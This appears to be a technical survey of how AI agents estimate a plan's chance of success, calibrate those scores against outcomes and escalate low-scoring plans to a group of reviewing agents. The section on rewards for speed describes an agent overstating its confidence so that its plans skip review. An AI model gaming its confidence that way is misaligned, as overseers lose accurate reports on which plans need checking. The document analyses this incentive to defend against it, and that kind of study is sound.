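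Records of past runs can supply these conditional probabilities, but only runs with no earlier failure count, so later steps have fewer usable records. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, only about 12 of 100 runs get through 20 steps without a failure, and only those 12 can be used to estimate how often step 21 succeeds.

### Retries and repairs

An agent that notices a failed step can often try again, so one failure need not ruin the plan. One approach that Lin and colleagues describe handles this by treating the agent as moving between a few states until it reaches final success or final failure. Suppose that an attempt to copy the records succeeds with probability 0.90, ends in an error that the agent notices and can retry with probability 0.08, and loses records unnoticed with probability 0.02. If $r$ is the chance that the copying eventually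 succeeds, then

$$r = 0.90 + 0.08\,r, \qquad r = \frac{0.90}{0.92} \approx 0.978$$

Using 0.978 in place of 0.90 raises the product for the whole migration from 0.755 to 0.82, which is above the threshold. The calculation treats the retries as independent, but if the copying fails because the new tables reject the old date format, every retry will fail for the same reason.

This method can score a plan before execution if past runs show how often each kind of step leads to success, failure or a retry. But it gives the same score to every plan with the same kinds of steps, so it can't detect a fault specific to one plan.

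Another solution is to count a step as failed only if it makes success impossible, so that one failed step does mean a failed plan. But applying this definition requires knowing whether the task can still be finished, which is usually as hard as estimating whether the plan will succeed.

### Two errors in opposite directions

In practice, the step scores are rarely accurate, and this error can work against the error from treating linked steps as independent. If each of 20 independent steps succeeds 90% of the time but the agent scores it 0.95, the product is 0.36 while the true chance of success is 0.12. Overconfident steps therefore make the product too high, and the excess grows in proportion as the plan gets longer. Positively linked steps make it too low. Writing $c_t$ for the score of step $t$, $p_t$ for its actual success rate and $R$ for the actual success rate of the plan, the total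 error is

$$\prod_t c_t - R = \underbrace{\Big(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Big)}_{\text{from inaccurate step scores}} - \underbrace{\Big(R - \prod_t p_t\Big)}_{\text{from links between steps}}$$

Lin and colleagues measured both parts by giving Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from 2024, chains of four unrelated questions. The model answered the four questions either in one shared context or in separate contexts. The questions were arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and trivia from TriviaQA, with 150 chains in each condition. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between score and success rate among chains with similar scores.

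| Questions and context | Right answers per question | Chains fully right | Gap for the product | Gap for a fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, shared | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic, separate | 79% | 38% | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Trivia, shared | 74% | 29% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Trivia, separate | 73% | 29% | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Overconfidence caused a much larger error than ignoring the link between steps. For arithmetic in a shared context, the product of the model's scores averaged 0.840, the product of its actual success rates was 0.372, and 0.420 of the chains succeeded. The inaccurate scores therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the link lowered it by 0.048. This was the only one of the four conditions with a measurable correlation between errors, and it was weak (0.089, 95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). A weak correlation is expected, since no question depended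 on the answer to another.

The fitted formula in the last column is a logistic regression on the mean, minimum, maximum, product and count of the step scores. It removed most of the error without modelling any link between steps. It is easy to apply to a plan before execution because it needs only the step scores. For the migration, the inputs would be 0.946, 0.90, 0.99, 0.755 and 5. But the test used questions with one right answer, and a company would have to refit the formula on its own plans and their outcomes.

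### Dependence in a simulated household

Steps in agent tasks usually build on one another, so Lin and colleagues also measured this dependence in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 512 attempts at 134 tasks, of up to 50 steps each. A hand-coded planner could calculate from any state how many steps remained to finish the task, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that number. The agent chose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so this is evidence about runs rather than plans written in advance.

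The researchers calculated the correlation between a step's outcome and a clean record up to that point. They compared repeated attempts at the same task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks wouldn't look like errors spreading from step to step. The correlation was 0.035, with an interval that barely excluded zero. It rose to 0.178 when a correct step meant an action the environment allowed, and to 0.395 when a correct step had to make progress. For Llama-3.1-8B, over 416 attempts, the three correlations were 0.021 (indistinguishable from zero), 0.267 and 0.265. The correlation therefore depends heavily on what counts as a correct step.

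Even a weak link between errors at different steps matters over a long run. After 20 steps, the product of Qwen's step success rates was 0.490, but the actual chance of having made no errors was 0.622. After 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274, so the product was about half the true value. These figures combine all the tasks, and some of the gap probably arises because hard tasks produce errors at many steps. A score that already accounts for task difficulty would need less correction.

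Qwen's step scores were also too low in this test, by 0.225 on average over the first ten steps and 0.311 over the last ten. Both errors lowered the product, whereas overconfidence had raised it in the chained questions. A fixed rule such as "always lower the product" would help with the chained questions but make the estimate worse here.

The running product of step scores also ranked attempts less accurately than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Its AUROC (the share of success–failure pairs in which the success scores higher) was 0.732 for Qwen and 0.662 for Llama, compared with 0.755 and 0.768 for the baseline. Anyone who scores plans by multiplying step scores should therefore check whether the product ranks them better than length alone.

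In ALFWorld, agents often repaired their errors but rarely went on to finish the task. In attempts where Qwen made an error, it later got back to where it had been before its first error about 60% of the time, as measured by the planner's remaining steps, but finished the task only 10% of the time. Llama's figures were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to repairs using up steps, which left too few to finish the task. A plan's score should therefore depend on both the agent's ability to make repairs and the time and money available for them.

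### Weighting the steps that go wrong

Some methods replace the product with a measure that gives more influence to certain steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, multiply each step's uncertainty $U_i$ by a weight $W_i$ and combine the results as a root mean square:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_i U_i)^2}$$

Squaring gives large values more influence than in an ordinary average. If we use the migration's failure probabilities as the uncertainties and set all the weights to 1, $U$ is 0.063. Doubling the weight of the copying step raises $U$ to 0.100. Neither figure is the probability that the plan will fail. Because the formula averages over steps, a plan of 100 equally doubtful steps gets the same value as a plan of 10 such steps, although the longer plan is more likely to fail.

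The step uncertainties come from token probabilities. The weights come from two distances that a language model measures: how far each step has strayed from the original question and how poorly an action's result fits the action. In the preferred version, a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of observations, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course. This model is trained on runs that people have labelled. The weights reflect signs of trouble, not how much harm a mistake would do, so deleting the old tables wouldn't receive extra weight for being irreversible.

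Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on three sets of questions, each question with one right answer, that agents answered using Wikipedia or web search. They report AUROC gains of up to 20% over earlier methods. SAUP needs a run that is in progress or finished, because a written plan contains no results to compare with the actions. A version for plans would need another source of weights, such as the company's own list of dangerous operations.

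### Measuring what the agent doesn't know

UProp, which Lin and colleagues describe, measures how strongly an agent's choices depend on things it doesn't know. Write $\theta$ for the unknown factors, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $s_0$ for the starting state and $h_{t-1}$ for everything that has happened before step $t$. The total is then a sum over steps:

$$I(\theta;\, a_{1:T} \mid s_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\theta;\, a_t \mid h_{t-1})$$

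Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $\theta$ would reduce the uncertainty about the action. Li and colleagues' test for doubt about the user's wishes is the same kind of quantity, with the possible readings of the request in place of $\theta$. UProp estimates each term by sampling alternative paths and comparing the actions they lead to. If some paths convert the dates before copying and others copy them unchanged, the copying step contributes a large term. As with repeated drafts, the comparison hardly reveals a false assumption that every path shares.

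The sum is an amount of information, so someone would still have to convert it into a probability of success. UProp also needs the results of earlier actions, which come from a run or a simulator. Sampling several paths on the live database would be dangerous, because a path that deletes the old tables changes the conditions for every later path. Before execution, the method is therefore practical only on a copy of the system.

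### Learning from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take a more direct approach and train a classifier to predict success from the record of a whole run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, reduces the token probabilities to 48 numbers. These describe confidence at the start and end, how it changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and how long the run and its steps are. A logistic regression then turns the numbers into a probability of success. One version uses all 48, and a sparser version drops those that add little.

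The method was tested on eight benchmarks. Seven are question sets in fields such as general knowledge, mathematics and science, and the eighth, GAIA, contains harder assistant tasks that require planning and tools. The table compares the sparser version with two simpler scores on three of the question sets. Each cell gives the calibration gap (lower is better), then AUROC (higher is better).

| Test | Stated confidence | Token probabilities of the last step, rescaled | Holistic Trajectory Calibration |
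|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the method nearly eliminated the calibration gap but hardly improved the ranking, so it would have been little better than the simpler scores at choosing which attempts to escalate. The improvement in ranking on GPQA, from 0.610 to 0.706, would be more useful for this.

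A classifier trained on one kind of task doesn't always work on another. After training on SimpleQA, the sparser version had a gap of 0.070 on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, which was slightly smaller than the gap after training on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA its gap was 0.304, three times the gap after training on GPQA itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on all seven question sets and applied it to GAIA, the gap was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a classifier trained on GAIA. But the classifier trained on GAIA ranked attempts better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647.

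Holistic Trajectory Calibration needs token probabilities from a run, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it can also work on a partly completed run. One could calculate similar features from the text of a plan by treating each written step as an action. But the classifier would have to be trained on plans with known outcomes, because a classifier trained on runs has learned from text that the agent wrote after seeing the results of its actions, and a plan contains no such text.

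## Correcting the scores against outcomes

Scores from any method are unverified until someone compares them with outcomes. To do this, the company in the migration example needs a calibration set, a record of past plans with their scores and known outcomes. The agent must have carried out each plan alone, because the score predicts how a plan will turn out when the agent works alone.

### Three measures on eight plans

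Suppose that the record holds eight plans.

| Plan | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | succeeded |
| B | 0.95 | succeeded |
| C | 0.90 | failed |
| D | 0.80 | succeeded |
| E | 0.75 | succeeded |
| F | 0.70 | failed |
| G | 0.65 | failed |
| H | 0.50 | failed |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the formal name for the calibration gap in the earlier tables. It sorts the plans into ranges of scores, called bins, and compares the average score in each bin with the success rate there. It then averages the differences, giving more weight to bins with more plans:

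$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}_m - \text{average score}_m\big|$$

One bin holds the scores of 0.80 and above, which belong to plans A to D. These scores average 0.90 and the plans succeed 75% of the time, a difference of 0.15. The other bin holds the scores of plans E to H, which average 0.65, and these plans succeed 25% of the time, a difference of 0.40. The ECE is the average of the two differences, 0.275. Four bins of two plans each would give 0.30 for the same record. Lin and colleagues warn that small bins inflate the ECE and that the choice of bins can change which method looks best.

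The Brier score is the average squared difference between a score and its outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It requires no bins, and here it is 0.26. The AUROC is 0.875, because the successful plan has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs of one success and one failure. The other two pairs both involve plan C, which failed but scored higher than D and E, which succeeded.

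Giving every plan a score of 0.5 would result in an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, both better than those of the agent's own scores, but it would be useless for choosing which plans to review.

If the company can review only half of its plans, only the ranking of the scores matters. It sends the four plans with the lowest scores to the group, and halving every score would not change which four it sends. The group then reviews three of the four plans that fail, but not plan C. Calibration matters when the company uses its costs to set a cut-off. Suppose review is worthwhile whenever a plan's chance of success is below 0.8. Plans A to D all score at least 0.8, but such plans succeed only 75% of the time, so by that rule they should have gone to the group too.

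### Fitting a correction

Recalibration replaces a raw score with the success rate that past outcomes suggest for it. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve,

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha c + \beta)}}$$

where $c$ is the raw score, $c'$ is the corrected one, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those that best fit the outcomes. With only two constants to estimate, it can work with a fairly small record, but the curve may have the wrong shape.

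Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of success. It goes through the plans in order of score, and wherever the success rate falls as the score rises, it averages the rates of neighbouring plans until the rate no longer falls. In the example, it gives F, G and H a score of 0, C, D and E a score of 0.67, and A and B a score of 1. The method is dangerous with a small record because it can give plans a score of 1, meaning certain success, on the basis of only two successes, as it does for A and B.

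Binning replaces each plan's score with the success rate of the plans in its score range. With the two bins above, A to D get 0.75 and E to H get 0.25. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.19, but the AUROC also falls, from 0.875 to 0.75, because plans in the same bin now have the same score. These figures overstate how well the correction works, since the same eight plans were used to fit and test it. A fair test needs different plans from those used for fitting.

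Recalibration can make scores match actual success rates without improving how they rank the work. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of whether its finished code was correct, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58, because Platt scaling applies an increasing curve, which doesn't change the order of the scores. When scores rank this poorly, an accurate correction moves most of them close to the overall success rate, which was 35%. With a threshold of 0.8, nearly every piece of work would then go to the group, which is expensive but consistent with how poorly the scores separate correct code from incorrect code.

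### What 50 past plans can show

Suppose the company has 50 past plans with scores between 0.70 and 0.80, and 31 of them succeeded. The migration plan's raw score, the product of its step scores, is 0.755. This falls in the same range, so binning corrects it to 31/50, or 0.62.

Fifty plans determine that rate only roughly. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the record. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ plans, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

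$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

which here runs from about 0.48 to 0.74. The raw score of 0.755 lies above the whole interval, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall.

How much the interval's width matters depends on the cut-off. The interval lies entirely below the company's threshold of 0.8, so the migration plan should go to the group even if the true rate is at the top of the interval. With a cut-off of 0.65, the true rate could be on either side. The corrected score of 0.62 would send the plan to review, but if two more of the 50 plans had succeeded, the score would have been 0.66 and the plan would have gone ahead. Binning makes this worse because every plan in the range has the same corrected score, so the decision would change for all of them at once.

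Estimating the rate to within 0.05 either way would take about 360 plans, and estimating it to within 0.02 would take more than 2,200. Even if ten out of ten plans succeed, the interval runs from 0.72 to 1, which doesn't establish that such plans succeed 80% of the time. The formula also requires the outcomes to be independent. If 20 of the 50 plans were near-copies of one migration, the interval would be too narrow.

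### How well agents predict their own success

The fictitious agent's scores were too high by about 0.13. Real agents have made much larger errors. Of the three that Kaddour and colleagues measured, Gemini 3 Pro's was the largest. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents change several files of an existing program. Before each attempt, an agent built on the same model as the one doing the task estimated the chance of success. It could read the program but not run or change it. The models are no longer the newest.

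| Model | Actual success | Predicted before starting | AUROC before starting | Predicted after finishing | AUROC after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |

For all three models, the estimates made before starting ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after seeing the finished code. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, and the 0.64 for Claude has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78. One possible explanation is that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewing agent. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. A finished plan could have the same effect on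 an agent that scores it.

Asking several models doesn't remove an error they share. When Kaddour and colleagues turned the three models' estimates from before they started into predictions of success or failure, the models agreed on 87% of tasks, but their shared prediction was correct on only 13% of those.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before scoring finished code lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by nearly the same amount on successes (0.11) and failures (0.12), and recalibration could make that correction better. For Gemini, they fell by 0.05 on successes and 0.18 on failures, and for Claude by 0.08 and 0.16. A larger fall on failures improves the ranking, though neither difference is statistically clear. Anyone who adds a critical prompt to plan scoring can make the same comparison to check whether the prompt helps separate good plans from bad ones or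 only lowers all the scores.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except among the Claude models.

A second experiment in that study had each model turn its estimates into decisions by offering it nine programming contracts in a row. Each accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code, and the model then saw the result. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success on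 more than half of the tasks. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly the same share and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 in effect raised its confidence threshold, cutting its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, although its ranking of the tasks did not improve.

The models' choices were also broadly consistent with their stated estimates, which suggests that better estimates would have led to better choices. But the contracts used only tasks that all the original models could solve or that none could, and an ordinary batch of plans would contain more borderline cases.

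Both studies measure how well models judge tasks rather than written plans, but they are closer to plan scoring than trivia tests are, because success required working code. The direction of agents' errors also varies with the kind of work. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a repeat of a data analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Most of its answers were between 30 and 70 out of 100. Their correlation with the actual frequencies was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none. Because this agent hedged while the programming agents were overconfident, a company should fit a separate correction for each kind of work.

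### Scores that change during a run

An agent can revise its estimate as it works. Lin and colleagues propose measuring the calibration of such estimates with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). At each checkpoint of a run, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed. TC-ECE pairs each estimate with the final outcome of its run, bins all the pairs together, and calculates the error as in ordinary ECE. Because it pools the checkpoints, estimates that are too high at one step can cancel out estimates that are too low at another. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the error for each step number separately and the largest of these errors.

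They tested the measure with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 300 questions from HotpotQA. The model could search for information and take at most six steps. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly and gave 954 estimates along the way. They again compared the measure with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

| Source of the estimate | TC-ECE | Largest error at one step | Brier score | AUROC |
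|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.028 | 0.260 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.046 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

The agent's stated confidence ranked the runs slightly better than the step count did, but was less well calibrated. Lin and colleagues conclude that, across their experiments, confidence taken from the agent's own responses doesn't consistently beat such a baseline. The test used questions with one right answer, and two-thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so the step count offered little information for ranking them.

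Isotonic regression removed most of the pooled error but hardly reduced the largest error at a single step. A correction fitted to estimates from all stages of a run may therefore be wrong for the estimate made before the run, which is the one used to decide whether to escalate. The company should fit its correction to scores that agents gave before starting a run.

For plans, a fair step-count baseline uses the number of steps the agent has written down, because nobody knows the final length of a run in advance. A baseline that used the final length would look impressive, since runs that took three steps succeeded 77.1% of the time, while those that reached the limit of six succeeded only 13.3% of the time.

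A better ranking requires better information. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activity of three small models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. Their predictions beat baselines that used only the models' outputs. The models were already carrying out the tasks, so the result doesn't show that the same signal is present when an agent has only written a plan.

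### Training an agent to give better scores

A developer can also change the scores at their source by rewarding the agent for accurate ones. The reward should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the agent earns the most on average by stating the true probability. For a score $c$ and an outcome $Y$ of 1 or 0, a reward based on the Brier score is $1 - (c - Y)^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

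$$1 - p(1-p) - (c - p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the score, and it is zero when $c = p$. For a plan with a 70% chance of success, the expected reward is highest when the score is 0.7.

Hathidara applied this reward to whole attempts. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tried each household task in ALFWorld six times. Hathidara labelled every step in an attempt with the attempt's final outcome, and training favoured successful attempts and steps whose stated confidence matched the outcome. Four versions of the reward lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the success rate.

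Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Assigning every step a confidence of 0.057 would have given a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so the best was only modestly better than this constant.

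The ranking also improved, which matters more for escalation. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. This is the closest the study comes to scoring a plan in advance. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, first-step confidence was no better than chance at separating them. The agent had learned to recognize hard tasks, but not attempts that had started badly. Training in TextWorld, a set of text games, did improve the first-step ranking of attempts at the same task, so the limitation may not be universal.

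High scores were also unreliable. Among the 10% of early steps in which the trained agents were most confident, 56–66% led to success, compared with 49% before training. If a company let such attempts run without review, at least a third would still fail.

Small additions to the reward can move scores away from the true probability. Two of Hathidara's four versions added $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the stated score, to discourage scores near 0 and 1. Adding this term to the plain Brier reward moves the best score from the true probability $p$ to $(p + 0.2)/1.4$, so when $p$ is 0.06, the agent earns the most by stating about 0.19. The two versions with this term ended with an ECE of 0.11–0.12, while the two that rewarded differences from the average score ended at about 0.05.

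In *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent gains its stated confidence as points if its answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong, as in a bet. Confidence below 0.1 counts as 0.1, and confidence above 0.9 counts as 0.9. This rule isn't proper, because the average reward is $(2p-1)c$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right and $c$ is the confidence after these limits are applied. The average grows with $c$ whenever $p$ is above one half. An agent would therefore earn the most by giving a plan with a 62% chance of success a score of 0.9 or more, and the plan would pass the company's threshold.

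The results were still good with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that searched Wikipedia to answer questions from eight test sets. The table shows averages across the eight sets.

| Training and correction | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.518 | 0.552 | 0.497 |
| The same, with scores rescaled afterwards | 0.151 | 0.538 | 0.249 |
| Reward with a Brier term | 0.188 | 0.682 | 0.258 |
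| DualStake | 0.178 | 0.712 | 0.220 |

Rescaling gave the lowest ECE but left the ranking close to chance. Both kinds of confidence training improved the ranking, and DualStake did so without reducing accuracy. On recorded shopping tasks, Hathidara found little difference in ranking among six forms of reward, some proper and some not. For choosing which plans to escalate, which rule is used in training may therefore matter less than whether one is used at all. If the company wants to compare the scores with a cut-off based on costs, training with a proper rule and then recalibrating is still the safer choice.

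Xu and colleagues also found that confidence stated after the last search but before the answer was better calibrated than confidence stated after the answer. They altered the model's internal activity and showed that the later score largely followed the earlier one. If the same holds for plans, an agent should state its confidence after gathering information and before writing the plan. That score couldn't reflect faults in the written plan, so the company would need a second score or a checker to catch them.

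### When models, tools or tasks change

A correction applies to one agent doing one kind of work with one set of tools. If the company replaces the model, plans that the new agent scores at 0.75 may succeed 80% of the time, but the old correction will still lower those scores to 0.62. The group would then review sound plans unnecessarily. If a tool becomes less reliable, the corrected scores are too high and bad plans run without review.

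Further training can reverse what a signal predicts. In Hathidara's experiments on recorded runs, the entropy of the model's word probabilities initially predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training then made the model much more certain of its wording, and the AUROC of the entropy signal was 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, an online shopping test. Low entropy had become a mild sign of failure, so an old correction that treated it as a sign of success would have given higher scores to runs that were more likely to fail.

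Such changes take time to detect from outcomes. If successes in the 0.70–0.80 range fell from 31 in 50 to 21 in 50, the difference would barely be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. The company therefore shouldn't wait for outcomes when it already knows about a change. It can record the model version, tools and type of task with every score, and start a new calibration set whenever one of them changes. Until that set is large enough, it can send more plans to review.

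### Outcomes that escalation hides

Once the company starts using its threshold, every plan that scores below 0.8 goes to the group, which may amend it. Nobody then learns whether the original would have succeeded, even though these are the plans for which the company most needs outcomes. The 50 plans in the example must therefore have been carried out before escalation began, or without being escalated.

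Using the outcomes of reviewed plans instead would be a serious mistake. Suppose the group repairs half of the plans that would have failed and damages none. Plans in the 0.70–0.80 range would then succeed 81% of the time after review, and the company might conclude that they meet its threshold of 0.8 and no longer need review. If it stopped reviewing them, their success rate would fall back to 62%. Lin and colleagues warn that using a score to decide when to intervene also affects which data are available for testing the score. They recommend switching the intervention off during evaluation or correcting for the selection.

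The company can't switch off review for every plan, but it can let a random share of low-stakes plans skip it. The draw has to be random. If a manager picked the exempt plans, they would probably be the ones that looked safest, and the record would be too favourable. When the chance of exemption varies, each outcome should count in inverse proportion to that chance:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i Y_i / q_i}{\sum_i 1 / q_i}$$

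The sums run over the exempted plans, $Y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $q_i$ is plan $i$'s chance of skipping review. Suppose the company exempts 20% of trivial plans and 5% of more important ones. Of 10 exempted trivial plans, 8 succeed, and of 5 exempted important ones, 2 do. The plain average is 0.67, but the weighted estimate is 0.53 because each important plan counts as 20 plans and each trivial one as 5.

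Exempting plans from review produces outcomes slowly and can't cover every plan. If 200 plans a year fall in this range and the company exempts 10%, collecting 50 outcomes takes two and a half years. Plans that could do permanent damage, such as the one that deletes the old tables, should never be exempt, so weighting can't recover their success rate. The company could instead run the original versions of those plans on a duplicate database while the group reviews them, although a duplicate without live customers would miss some failures.

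### Rewards for speed

Review takes time, and plans with high scores skip it, so an agent has a reason to overstate its confidence if its training or its operator rewards quick completion. Lin and colleagues warn that training objectives that use confidence can create incentives to manipulate the signal without fixing the underlying errors.

Even a proper scoring rule does little to discourage overstated confidence in plans close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a plan has a 70% chance of success. Stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 reduces the average Brier reward by only $(0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01$, so any bonus above 0.01 for skipping review creates an incentive to overstate. For a plan with a 79% chance, a bonus of just over 0.0001 is enough. Giving the Brier reward more weight narrows the range of plans for which this incentive exists, but it always remains for some plans just below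 the threshold.

The company can remove the bonus, or get the score from a separate model that isn't rewarded for speed. It can also look for an unusual number of scores just above 0.8. Recalibration alone is a poor defence, because if the agent gives 0.8 both to plans with a true chance of 0.8 and to plans with a true chance of 0.65, the correction lowers them all to the same figure, and the company can no longer tell which ones needed review.

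## How a group of agents reviews a plan and reaches a decision

The migration plan's corrected score of 0.62 is below the threshold, so the system sends the plan to three reviewers. The designers must decide what the reviewers see, whether they write plans of their own, what they tell each other, how to combine their opinions into one decision, and when to end the review. Most of the methods below come from research on questions with one right answer, so their results may not hold for plans.

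### What the reviewers see, write and exchange

Reviewers need the goal, the constraints, the plan, and a list of which facts the acting agent has looked up and which it has assumed. They also need read-only access to the database so they can check those assumptions instead of repeating them. The system can withhold the acting agent's confidence score and its arguments for the plan at first, because a persuasive argument could lead reviewers to overlook the same faults the agent missed.

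For the same reason, each reviewer can draft its own migration plan before reading the first one. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) uses this approach for answering questions, with three different models each writing an answer, an explanation and a confidence score before seeing the others' work. A reviewer that drafts its own plan might include a comparison of the records as a matter of routine, without having to notice that the five-step plan lacks one.

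Then the reviewers exchange views. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) gives a version of the prompt for ReConcile's later rounds. Each agent receives the question, its previous answer, and the other agents' answers, reasoning and confidence. It has to state which points it agrees or disagrees with and why, then either keep its answer or change it, and give a confidence score again.

Longer messages don't always help a group agree. In *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation* (Medina, 2026), five agents answered graduate-level science questions. When they shared only their answers, about 15 tokens each per round, the group got 70.9% right and reached clear agreement on 59% of questions. When they shared about 600 characters of reasoning, it got 72.2% right but reached clear agreement on only 34%. The difference in accuracy may be chance, since the two sets of runs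 already differed by more than that before the agents exchanged any messages. Very short messages would still be a poor choice for reviewing plans, because a reviewer that sends only "reject" doesn't tell the others what problem it found, such as a missing comparison.

At the end, the group returns one of five decisions to the acting agent:

- **Approve:** carry out the plan unchanged.
- **Amend:** add a comparison of the records before the deletion.
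- **Replace:** carry out a reviewer's draft instead.
- **Stop:** abandon the migration, for example because the new tables can't hold the data.
- **Ask a person:** find out from the company whether to keep closed accounts.

An amended plan is a new plan, so the old score of 0.62 no longer applies. The amended plan should go through the rule checks again before the agent acts.

### Why plans are harder to vote on than answers

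A program can count agents' votes on a multiple-choice question, because two agents that choose option B have given the same answer. Three agents that draft migration plans, however, will produce three different plans, each with one vote. The group could instead vote on each choice within the plans, but this can combine parts of sound plans into an unsound one.

Suppose that the three drafts handle customers' changes during the copying in different ways:

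| | Keep the application open | Copy the changes afterwards | Write each change to both sets of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft 2 | No | No | No |
| Draft 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Each draft is safe. The first draft copies the changes in a second pass, the second closes the application so that there are no changes, and the third records every change twice. The majority plan loses the changes because it keeps the application open and does nothing to preserve them. All three reviewers would reject it if they saw it as a whole.

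It is therefore safer to choose one complete draft and revise it to address specific objections. If the group does merge drafts, the reviewers should read the result from start to finish.

### Five rules for choosing a plan

| Rule | How the group decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on whole plans | The plan with the most votes wins | The majority can miss a fault that one reviewer found |
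| Score on set criteria | Reviewers grade each plan against a list, and the total decides | High grades can offset a fatal weakness |
| List objections | A valid objection blocks the plan until someone resolves it | False objections hold up good plans |
| Appoint a judge | One agent reads the plans and arguments and decides | The judge's mistakes become the group's |
| Choose the most typical plan | The plan most like the others wins | A necessary step that only one draft contains counts against it |

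Workforce0's *AI Council*, the documentation of a software product, gives an example of the last rule. Several models draft plans in parallel. The system compares the number of steps in each draft, the roles assigned to them and the dependencies between them, then selects the draft most similar to the rest. The documentation reports no test of whether this method selects better plans.

The database example shows how the rule can fail. The similarity of two drafts is the number of steps they share divided by the number of distinct steps in the two combined. The first draft has the original five steps. The second adds a report to management, and the third adds the comparison of records. The first draft shares five of six steps with each of the others, for an average similarity of 0.83. The second and third share only five of seven with each other, so each averages 0.77. The rule picks the first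 draft because it has only the steps common to all three, so the necessary comparison of records is lost along with the optional report.

After selecting a draft plan, Workforce0 has a model grade it from 0 to 5 on each of five criteria: coverage, feasibility, dependencies, missing context and ambiguity. If the total is below 20, the system revises the plan once. A plan that scores 0 on missing context and 5 on the other four criteria totals 20, so it isn't revised. Setting a minimum grade for each criterion would prevent this.

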